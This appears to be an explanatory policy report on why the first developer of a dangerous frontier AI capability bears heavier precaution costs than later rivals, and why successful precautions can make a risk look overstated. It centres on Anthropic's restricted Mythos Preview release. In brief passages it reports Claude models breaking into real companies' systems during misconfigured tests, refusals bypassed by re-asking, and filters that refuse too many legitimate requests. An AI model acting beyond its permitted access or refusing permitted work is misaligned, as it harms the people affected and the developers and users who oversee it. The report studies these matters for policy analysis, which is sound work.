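# Safety obligations for the first and later developers of similar frontier AI models, and how precautions can hide the risk they prevent

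## What are the two problems, and how are they connected?

The company that first builds an advanced AI model with a dangerous ability usually has to test it, guard it and sometimes hold it back, while companies that build similar models later can often release them with fewer precautions. This imbalance is harder to correct because when precautions work, little harm occurs, and people may conclude that there was never much danger.

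Both problems arose in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to make it generally available. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.5 with fewer limits on who could use it, and no cyber catastrophe followed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics concluded Anthropic had exaggerated, reasoning that GPT-5.5 was about as capable and its launch did no great damage. Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reached a similar conclusion a month after Anthropic's announcement.

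### Frontier models and the precautions around them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were frontier models when they were released. A chess program is not one, however well it plays. Generality matters because a model can gain a dangerous ability as a by-product of improving at something else. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity came directly from its broader skill at understanding and modifying complex software.

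Developers test these models and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law calls for stronger safeguards. One such threshold is the point at which a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A developer sets out its thresholds in a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is its published policy for testing for and responding to severe risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

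A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold if safeguards make it safe enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates two decisions. The developer first asks whether the model could enable extreme harm if released without additional safeguards. If so, it asks whether the model is safe enough to release with them. Developers can also add safeguards without proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so for new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

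A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code, a limit on who may have an account, or protection against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters). For example, Anthropic's June 2026 release offered one model in two forms. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 is the version of Claude Mythos 5 for general use, with limits on what users can do.

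Precaution is the wider term and covers any step taken to avoid harm, including safeguards, delay, restricted release and refusal to release. Anthropic, for example, restricted the release of Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

Many of these measures work only while the developer keeps the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models. Its developer cannot recall it, and a user with modest skill can train it to stop refusing requests.

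### Absolute, marginal and residual risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. This section uses a hypothetical example with invented figures, in which the only harm is an attack that shuts down a hospital's network for a week. Nobody in the example can carry out this attack without help from a highly capable model. Because the severity is fixed, the risk is the number of attacks expected in a year.

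| Situation | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|
| No developer has a capable model | 0 |
| The first developer releases its model without safeguards | 20 |
| The first developer releases its model with safeguards instead | 2 |
| A later developer adds a similar model without safeguards | 17 |
| The first developer then drops its own safeguards | 20 |

Absolute risk is the total risk from one model or from all models together. It is 20 attacks a year for the first developer's unguarded model, and 17 for both models together after the later developer's release.

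Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For the guarded model, it is 2 attacks. The safeguards prevent the other 18, which nobody can count because they never happen.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, meaning a particular state of the world. The later developer's release adds 15 attacks to a world that had 2. If the first developer then removes its safeguards, its model adds only 3 more, because most attackers have already gone to the later developer's unguarded model. Compared with a world that has no capable models, however, the first developer's unguarded model adds 20. The same model's marginal risk can therefore be 3 or 20 attacks, depending on the baseline.

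Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to two. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI models, for example one with 2023 technology only. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Developers don't consistently state which one they use, and sometimes a definition of marginal risk assumes one without saying so. For example, the glossary in Bengio and colleagues describes marginal risk as the increase beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose, which is a post-AI baseline.

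Neither choice is a mistake in itself. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because absolute risk is hard to quantify when catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. A developer deciding whether to switch off its filters tomorrow needs the smaller figure, 3, while a government assessing how much danger the new capability has added needs the 20. The problem arises when people use the smaller figure to answer the government's question. Under a post-AI baseline, every new model can look acceptably safe compared with the last one while the total risk keeps rising.

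### The unequal burden

Two developers with equally capable models seem to owe the public the same care, because an attacker gains as much from one model as from the other. But when the first developer decides whether to release its model, nobody else has the capability, so any comparison with what is already available attributes all the danger to that model. A later developer can present its own release as a small addition because a comparable model already exists.

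That claim would be false in the example, because the first developer's model was guarded and the later release raised the total from 2 to 17. It would be true only if attackers could already use the earlier model. This is an easy mistake to make because news coverage and benchmark tables show which capabilities exist but give much less information about who can use them.

Some of the difference between first and later developers may be fair. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly to give defenders a head start on repairing their software, and a similar model released after those repairs would enter a somewhat safer world. That would justify lighter precautions to the extent that defenders have finished the repairs, but the mere fact that someone else went first would not.

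### The missing evidence

The other problem would exist even if there were only one AI developer. Suppose it guards its model well and a year passes without a serious attack. The safeguards may have prevented attacks, or there may have been none to prevent, and the year looks much the same either way. People tend to conclude that there was no danger. This is the preparedness paradox, the tendency to judge a danger overblown because preparation kept the damage small. The phrase dates back to at least 1949 and came back into use during the COVID-19 pandemic.

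In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin considered why there were no visible disasters after the Mythos announcement. The guardrails might be working, breaches might not have been noticed yet, criminals might be slow to change their methods, or Mythos might really be far ahead of the models that attackers could get. The lack of visible disasters is consistent with each of these, as well as with the sceptics' explanation that the model was never so dangerous. Wiblin put the chance that the capabilities had been overstated at about even, but did not think the lack of visible disasters was strong evidence that they had been. How much a quiet period should change anyone's view depends on how likely it would have been if the danger were real.

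Some incidents did become public, however. Reuters noted that in May Google reported that a major cybercrime group had used AI to find an unknown software flaw and was planning to exploit it on a mass scale. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that come with released versions. The four cases were accidents in testing, so they reveal little about what criminals would do with such a model. But they give some evidence of what the models can do without those safeguards, which the public record of a guarded model cannot provide.

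Some people who doubted Anthropic had objections that didn't depend on the absence of harm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected the day after the announcement, too early to cite a period without incidents. His article *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* argued that a key test had made the model's job easier than in real life by turning off a protective feature, and that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work. Security professionals who spoke to Reuters said that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, since organisations already had more than they could check and repair. Tests can support or refute objections like these. The absence of a disaster is much weaker evidence that the risk was overstated, because good precautions can produce the same result.

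Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Successful precautions make the dilemma worse because they prevent the incidents that would settle the question. A government that waits can usually expect to learn something, but here it could wait for years and learn little about what the model would do without safeguards.

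### How a quiet record becomes an argument

Each problem can occur alone. If everybody knew exactly how dangerous a capability was, the first developer might still bear more of the burden of safety than later ones. A developer with no rivals would still struggle to prove that its safeguards had been necessary. When developers compete and the danger is uncertain, the first developer's success in preventing harm gives its rivals a reason to take fewer precautions.

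In the invented figures, observers see about 2 attacks a year while only the guarded model is available. They take this to be the danger of the capability, but it is the risk that remains when one model is well guarded. A later developer finishes a similar model, looks at the same record, and argues that such models have been in use for a year with hardly any harm, so heavy safeguards would be a waste of money. It releases its model without them, and attacks rise from 2 to 17 a year. The developer can make this mistake honestly, by using a record made under heavy safeguards to predict what will happen without them.

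This also hurts the first developer, because its warnings now look like marketing. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already accused Anthropic of this. The next time the first developer wants to hold a model back, its investors and customers can call the earlier warning a false alarm, whether or not it was one.

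The sceptics in the opening case were right to look at a rival's release, because it can provide real evidence. If a similar model is released with weak safeguards and attackers have had time to use it, a continued lack of harm is much stronger evidence about the danger than the first developer's record could be. But the models have to be similar, and these were less similar than many people thought. Epoch AI found that some of the comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber capability, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. So the uneventful launch of GPT-5.5 is good evidence about GPT-5.5 but weaker evidence about the model that Anthropic held back.

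### Who counts as first

The first developer is the one whose model first reaches a given dangerous capability. This is not always the first to release, because a developer may keep a finished model to itself for months. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), by August 2026 Anthropic had built two successors to Mythos 5, and its staff were already relying heavily on the stronger one to write software and automate engineering work. A named model's release date also doesn't establish when it reached a capability, because later versions can do more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that a newer version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated network attack that the version it tested earlier could not.

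A company can also be first in one field and later in another, such as ahead on cyberattacks but a year behind on biology. Outsiders mostly see release dates, so if a cautious developer keeps a model in-house for four months and a rival reaches the same capability and releases in the meantime, the public will think the rival got there first. The rival may think so too, and may not know that anyone else has already studied the danger. Some of the risk exists before release, because thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model used inside a company can damage the systems it has access to.

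## Why do precautions cost the first developer more than those who follow?

The first developer to reach a dangerous capability has to discover the danger, work out how to measure it and design safeguards with little to copy from. Later developers can learn from the results cheaply. Other costs, such as running misuse filters, fall on every developer that chooses to be careful, and competition gives each a reason to avoid them.

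### What the first developer pays for

Much of the expense comes before the model earns anything. Tests written for weaker models may be too easy for a new one, so its developer has to invent harder ones to find out what it can do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls exploratory safety research a fixed, upfront cost whose benefits spill over to other companies, and suspects that firms do too little of it for that reason. Even the leading developers skip some demanding tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run human uplift trials on their flagship models. These controlled experiments measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm.

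Safeguards cost money to design and then to run. Anthropic uses classifiers, filters that check a model's output for material that could help someone make a biological weapon. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts their cost at close to 5% of total inference costs (the cost of running the model for users) for some models. A later developer that runs similar classifiers also pays to run them, but it can save on the design work.

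Delaying a release uses up part of the first developer's lead. Anthropic released the guarded Fable 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Shortly before that release, it warned that competitors might offer similar models without safety measures within 6 to 12 months, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. A two-month delay would use up a third of a 6-month lead, or a sixth of a 12-month lead.

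Safeguards can also disrupt legitimate customers' work. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its forthcoming Astra model might flag legitimate work as cyber misuse and slow, pause or stop it (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic was updating its Fable and Mythos models at the time, partly because customers had complained that they refused too many legitimate requests. A security firm testing a client's network needs much the same help as an attacker, so cyber filters can be most frustrating for the customers with the best reason to buy.

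The best-documented lost sale came from limits on use. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It lost the contract, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. In June the Pentagon said it would use a range of AI systems and no longer depend on one provider (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could have set these limits without being first to any capability, but the case shows how rivals can gain from a competitor's restraint.

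Finally, a developer that raises the alarm draws attention to itself. One result was Altman's charge of fear-based marketing. Another came within days of Fable 5's release, when the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended on national security grounds. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune that such interventions had a "chilling effect" on research. But the government didn't single out the first developer for long, as the Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

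### What later developers gain

A later developer can read the first developer's published test results and descriptions of safeguards. Just knowing that a capability is possible helps a later developer decide where to look and which tests to run first.

A later developer may also be able to train on the outputs of the first developer's model. In this method, known as distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without its developer repeating the research behind them. It doesn't gain the stronger model's filters and account checks, which are separate from the model itself. Withholding a stronger model protects the first developer against distillation, since rivals can't query it.

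Computing costs fall as well. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on key benchmarks in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. Before releasing its own model, a later developer can also see which customers are buying, what they complain about and whether the government has stepped in.

These advantages make precautions cheaper for later developers, so in principle they could take more precautions than the first developer for the same money. Whether they do depends on what they gain by being careless.

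### A two-developer example

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each decides whether to add safeguards to its own. In this example, with invented figures, a release earns 10 and safeguards cost 3. A developer that adds safeguards when its rival doesn't also loses 2 in business to that rival. Each release without safeguards does 8 of harm to outsiders. The example adds these harms together, which may not be accurate for real models if attackers can substitute one for another.

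| Choice | Developer A earns | Developer B earns | Harm to outsiders | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| A careful, B careless | 5 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Both careless | 10 | 10 | 16 | 4 |

If A is careful, B earns 7 by being careful and 12 by being careless. If A is careless, B earns 5 by being careful and 10 by being careless. Carelessness earns B 5 more either way, because it saves the 3 that safeguards cost and either gains B 2 in the contest for customers or avoids a loss of 2. The same is true for A. Yet each switch from careful to careless leaves society 5 worse off, since the developer gains 5 while its rival loses 2 and outsiders lose 8.

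Amodei calls the situation a negative externality, meaning harm that falls on people outside the transaction. That description fits the table better than the prisoner's dilemma he also fears, in which companies drop their classifiers to save money. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The developers in the table are not in one, because they earn 10 each when both are careless and only 7 when both are careful. If they made a deal between themselves, it would be to drop the safeguards.

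It would become a prisoner's dilemma if the developers shared enough of the damage. Suppose every unguarded release also cost each developer 2, perhaps because an accident made the public distrust all AI companies. Each would then earn 6 if both were careless, less than the 7 each would earn if both were careful, but each would still gain by being careless. Without an agreement, care would be the better choice only if a developer bore more than 5 of the harm from its own release.

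### Models of races and release timing

The table leaves out time. In Qi's analysis, two firms each choose when to release an AI model. Quality improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better model does less harm. A firm's profit is its model's quality multiplied by its market share, discounted for later release. In the worked example, the first firm to release takes 70% of the market and the other 30%.

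In this example, a firm releases too early almost entirely because it fears its rival, and very little because it ignores the harm. Without a rival, it would wait until time 2.40 in the model's units even if it cared nothing about harm, because waiting improves its product. The best time for society is 2.64, when quality is about 93% of its maximum. With a rival, the firm releases at 0.38, when quality is about 32% of its maximum. At that point, 70% of the market with a poor product is worth as much to the firm as 30% later with a much better one.

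Adding more firms makes the release come even earlier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms leads them to favor speed more.

Qi's result depends heavily on the assumption that a better model is a safer one. That is reasonable for faults such as unreliable answers, but it fits Mythos Preview badly, because its hacking skill was a by-product of general improvement. A firm could delay releasing such a model to improve it and make it more dangerous. The paper, which Qi labels preliminary, also has both firms releasing at the same time, although it proves earlier that either would gain by releasing slightly before the other.

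Qi finds that when one firm is faster, it rushes to release, while the slower firm takes its time because it can no longer come first. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind pushed participants toward unsafe development, even when this carried a substantial risk to themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind. In each round, a company advances 1 step if it develops safely, at some cost, or 1.5 steps if it develops unsafely, with a higher risk of a setback. After a hidden number of rounds, the company in front wins 100.

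Qi's slower firm has already lost the bigger share of the market, so it would gain nothing by rushing. In the game, a company that is behind can still win, and unsafe steps are the quickest way to catch up. Frontier AI seems closer to the game, because a company that is second with one generation of models can be first with the next.

In other models, the racers have more reason to hold back because a disaster would hurt them too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that face a common danger. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains that secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, because the longer a firm's internal progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it becomes to break an agreement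 to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead rival countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

These arguments are strongest for disasters that would also harm the competing developers, and weaker for something like a week-long shutdown of a hospital's network, where most of the victims are outsiders. Some models of the race also leave out the first developer's research costs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, which rules out a leader paying for research that its rival copies.

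### How much safety practices differ

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares companies' practices twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. They graded each company from F (0) to A+ (4.3) in each area they reviewed, and the institute averaged the grades.

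| Company | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for safety framework | Has published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
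| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The top three companies in the index also build some of the most capable models, as one would expect if first developers carried more of the burden. But these companies are also rich, closely watched and subject to different laws from their Chinese competitors, and the index can't separate these explanations.

It measures openness as well as safety. The institute relies mainly on public information, has to take companies' official reports as truthful and can't see, for example, how much they spend on protecting model weights. A careful but secretive company would score badly. Four of the nine companies didn't return its survey, and answering the survey is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is a policy position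 more than a safety practice. The reviewers also decided for themselves how much each indicator counted within each area. These limitations make the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind hard to interpret. They matter less when comparing Anthropic with Mistral, whose scores are more than two points apart.

### The case that care pays

In the two-developer table, a developer that uses safeguards when its rival doesn't loses customers. Some people in the industry expect the opposite, at least with business customers, who have reputations and data to protect and may prefer a supplier they trust. If being the only careful developer won more than 3 in business from the rival, the gain would cover the cost of the safeguards, and both developers would choose them without being told to.

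Some evidence suggests that restraint and commercial success can go together. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, the month it announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview, according to figures from the financial technology company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). These figures don't establish that safety attracted the customers, who may have preferred Claude for their work. The same article quotes an executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

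Customers are more likely to reward safety when they suffer from its absence. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A company that eliminated them would have a better product, so competition encourages companies to try. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward, because customers can't easily tell which supplier has prevented one. Trout also notes that start-ups under pressure to grow may see falling behind as a greater threat to their survival than an unlikely disaster.

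The first developer can also make safeguards cheaper for everyone. Suppose the safeguards in the example, which cost 3, take 2 to design and 1 to run. If the first developer publishes its design, the later one can be careful for 1 and earn 9. It would still earn 12 by being careless, but the gain from carelessness falls from 5 to 3. Care would also be worthwhile if it brought in only a little more than 1 in extra business. Publishing a safeguard therefore helps even when the first developer can't recover what it spent on the design.

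Being careful early can also give a developer influence over the rules. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported and helped craft transparency laws in California and New York. In the example, a careful developer with a careless rival earns 5, and a law that forces the rival to be careful raises this to 7. Outsiders also benefit, because the harm to them falls by 8. The same incentive could lead a company to promote rules that suit its own methods and burden its competitors, so its support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is good.

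A company may also accept lower profits because it cares about the harm. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated public benefit purpose. This lets its directors spend money on safety but doesn't require a particular amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety, and took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own.

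### Is there a race to the top?

Anthropic has popularised the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that safety is compatible with success and so pressures its competitors to improve. The spread of safety frameworks is a rough test of this idea.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published one three months later, and Google DeepMind did so eight months after Anthropic. Meta and xAI took about 17 months, and xAI's first version was a draft. In July 2026, 34 months after Anthropic's policy appeared, the Future of Life Institute reported that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had none. Anthropic expected competitors to need only 6 to 12 months to match its most dangerous model. If that is typical, some developers can copy a capability well before they adopt a policy to govern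 it.

Competition may not explain all the frameworks that did appear. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the Paris deadline. Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise but missed the deadline, which suggests that a deadline without a penalty works on only some companies.

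Some practices have spread faster. In September 2026, five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it would at first limit Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but it had also concluded that Astra reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which would be reason enough to limit access.

A leader's example can also lower standards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its policy the promise to pause development if safety fell behind. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes this as the loss of the policy's only real brake. One Future of Life Institute reviewer judged that the change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

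## What happened when developers held back or restricted their most capable models?

Developers that restricted their most capable models gave defenders some time, and several other companies partly followed their example. But rivals still built comparable models, in one case within weeks. The three main cases all involve Anthropic, which added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and delayed a new model at the end of 2026.

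### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Nine months before Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy led it to take a precaution it wasn't sure it needed. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic had to move up a level when a model reached a capability threshold, or when the company couldn't yet say the model was far enough below it.

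Anthropic had launched all its earlier models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first to launch under ASL-3, a standard designed to withstand sophisticated attackers without government backing.

Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. But according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had started preparing them because it expected a model might soon need them. Introducing them early let the company test and improve them before they became essential. It could also remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

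The main protection against misuse was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. They monitor both what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of information about these weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on question after question and so let an attacker collect a long series of steps towards a weapon. Anthropic wasn't trying to block single public facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It ran a bug bounty programme to test the filters, and used slower checks to look for jailbreaks that had got through. When it found one, it could generate similar attacks and train a new filter on them. Anthropic allows some users to work without the filters.

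More than 100 security controls protected the weights. For example, two people had to approve access to them, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. Weights are large files, so this limit makes stealing them slow and gives security staff a better chance of noticing.

Some rivals took similar steps. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, in July 2025, it applied its safeguards for high biological capability without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. Bengio and colleagues found the same reasoning at several companies that year. Anthropic's example may have helped, but these companies also had their own reason to act, because they could no longer rule out the danger through testing. Developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral had no published safety framework, so outsiders could not tell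 when they would take such a step.

The early start gave Anthropic working protections and experience using them before it knew the protections were needed. Starting early didn't show that Opus 4 was dangerous, and Anthropic never said it did.

### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview case began when a draft Anthropic blog post leaked because of human error and a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, Anthropic predicted a wave of models that could exploit software flaws in ways that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

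On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

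The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them. For many other flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had found without helping attackers in the meantime.

These examples show that Mythos Preview could find flaws that people had missed, but not that earlier models would have missed them too. Epoch AI separately assessed how well the model found flaws and how well it wrote exploits, which are code that takes advantage of flaws. It judged Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, but the evidence on finding flaws was less clear.

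One reason for doubt came from curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The start-up AISLE also claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

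If Epoch AI is right, restricting Mythos Preview mainly denied attackers help turning flaws into working attacks. Other models could already give them a good deal of help finding flaws.

### Who received access, and on what terms

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model in defensive cybersecurity. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which builds competing models. These partners and about 40 other organisations could use the model to search their own code and open-source software for flaws, and to test their systems' resistance to attack.

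Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. Partners would share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Developers had held models back before Claude Mythos Preview, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. But according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos was the first model for which Anthropic published a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) without making the model commercially available. Willison (2026) supported the decision the day it was announced, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to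 me*.

Anthropic planned to keep this level of capability from the public only until it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It wanted to try them first on a less risky Opus model. It also warned that defending the world's software might take years, while AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months. The safeguards needed for a wider release could therefore be ready long before defenders had finished their repairs.

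In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of the world's companies were still outside the programme. They benefited when a partner repaired software they used, but they couldn't use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

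### OpenAI's restricted model and the marketing charge

OpenAI soon introduced a restricted model of its own. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a model modified for cybersecurity, which OpenAI offered to vetted experts in a limited rollout. Anthropic's restriction probably cost it more in lost sales, because it was withholding a general-purpose model that customers would also have bought for ordinary programming.

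Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, but his own company, OpenAI, limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted experts, accepting that some cyber capabilities were too risky to offer to everyone. He could still have been right that Anthropic exaggerated, because the announcement brought Anthropic a lot of attention, the partners were potential paying customers, and much of the early evidence came from Anthropic itself.

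Anthropic's commercial interest in its warning is a reason to look for outside evidence, but that evidence mostly supported the warning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

### How similar models reached the public

GPT-5.5 became publicly available within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, and Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Epoch AI noted that Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. So about two months after the announcement, the public could use a model of roughly the same class as Mythos Preview, with limits on dangerous requests.

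In October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement, a temporary restriction on one model, with a standing system of three access levels based on who users are and what work they do. Security professionals who qualify can use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer of the filters that block cyber requests. The original Glasswing partners moved to a level called Specialized Access.

That arrangement can't work for open-weight models, whose developers don't control who uses them. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

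The best open-weight model in these tests was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short exercises it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and on longer simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It did not match Mythos Preview. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed US models in a joint British and American assessment, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

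If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. The AI Security Institute warned against predicting this with any confidence, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps that open-weight developers might not repeat at the same speed.

Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the July tests, sometimes refused a task, but the institute overcame this by asking again a few times. One long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the Claude models. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than they did, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

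These dates put limits on the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders. Some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and they had it for about two more months before Anthropic sold a similar model to the public. They probably had longer before anyone could download an equivalent without safeguards. Their head start over users of GPT-5.5 depends on how similar the two models were.

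### The gap on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute compared them on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model attacks without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

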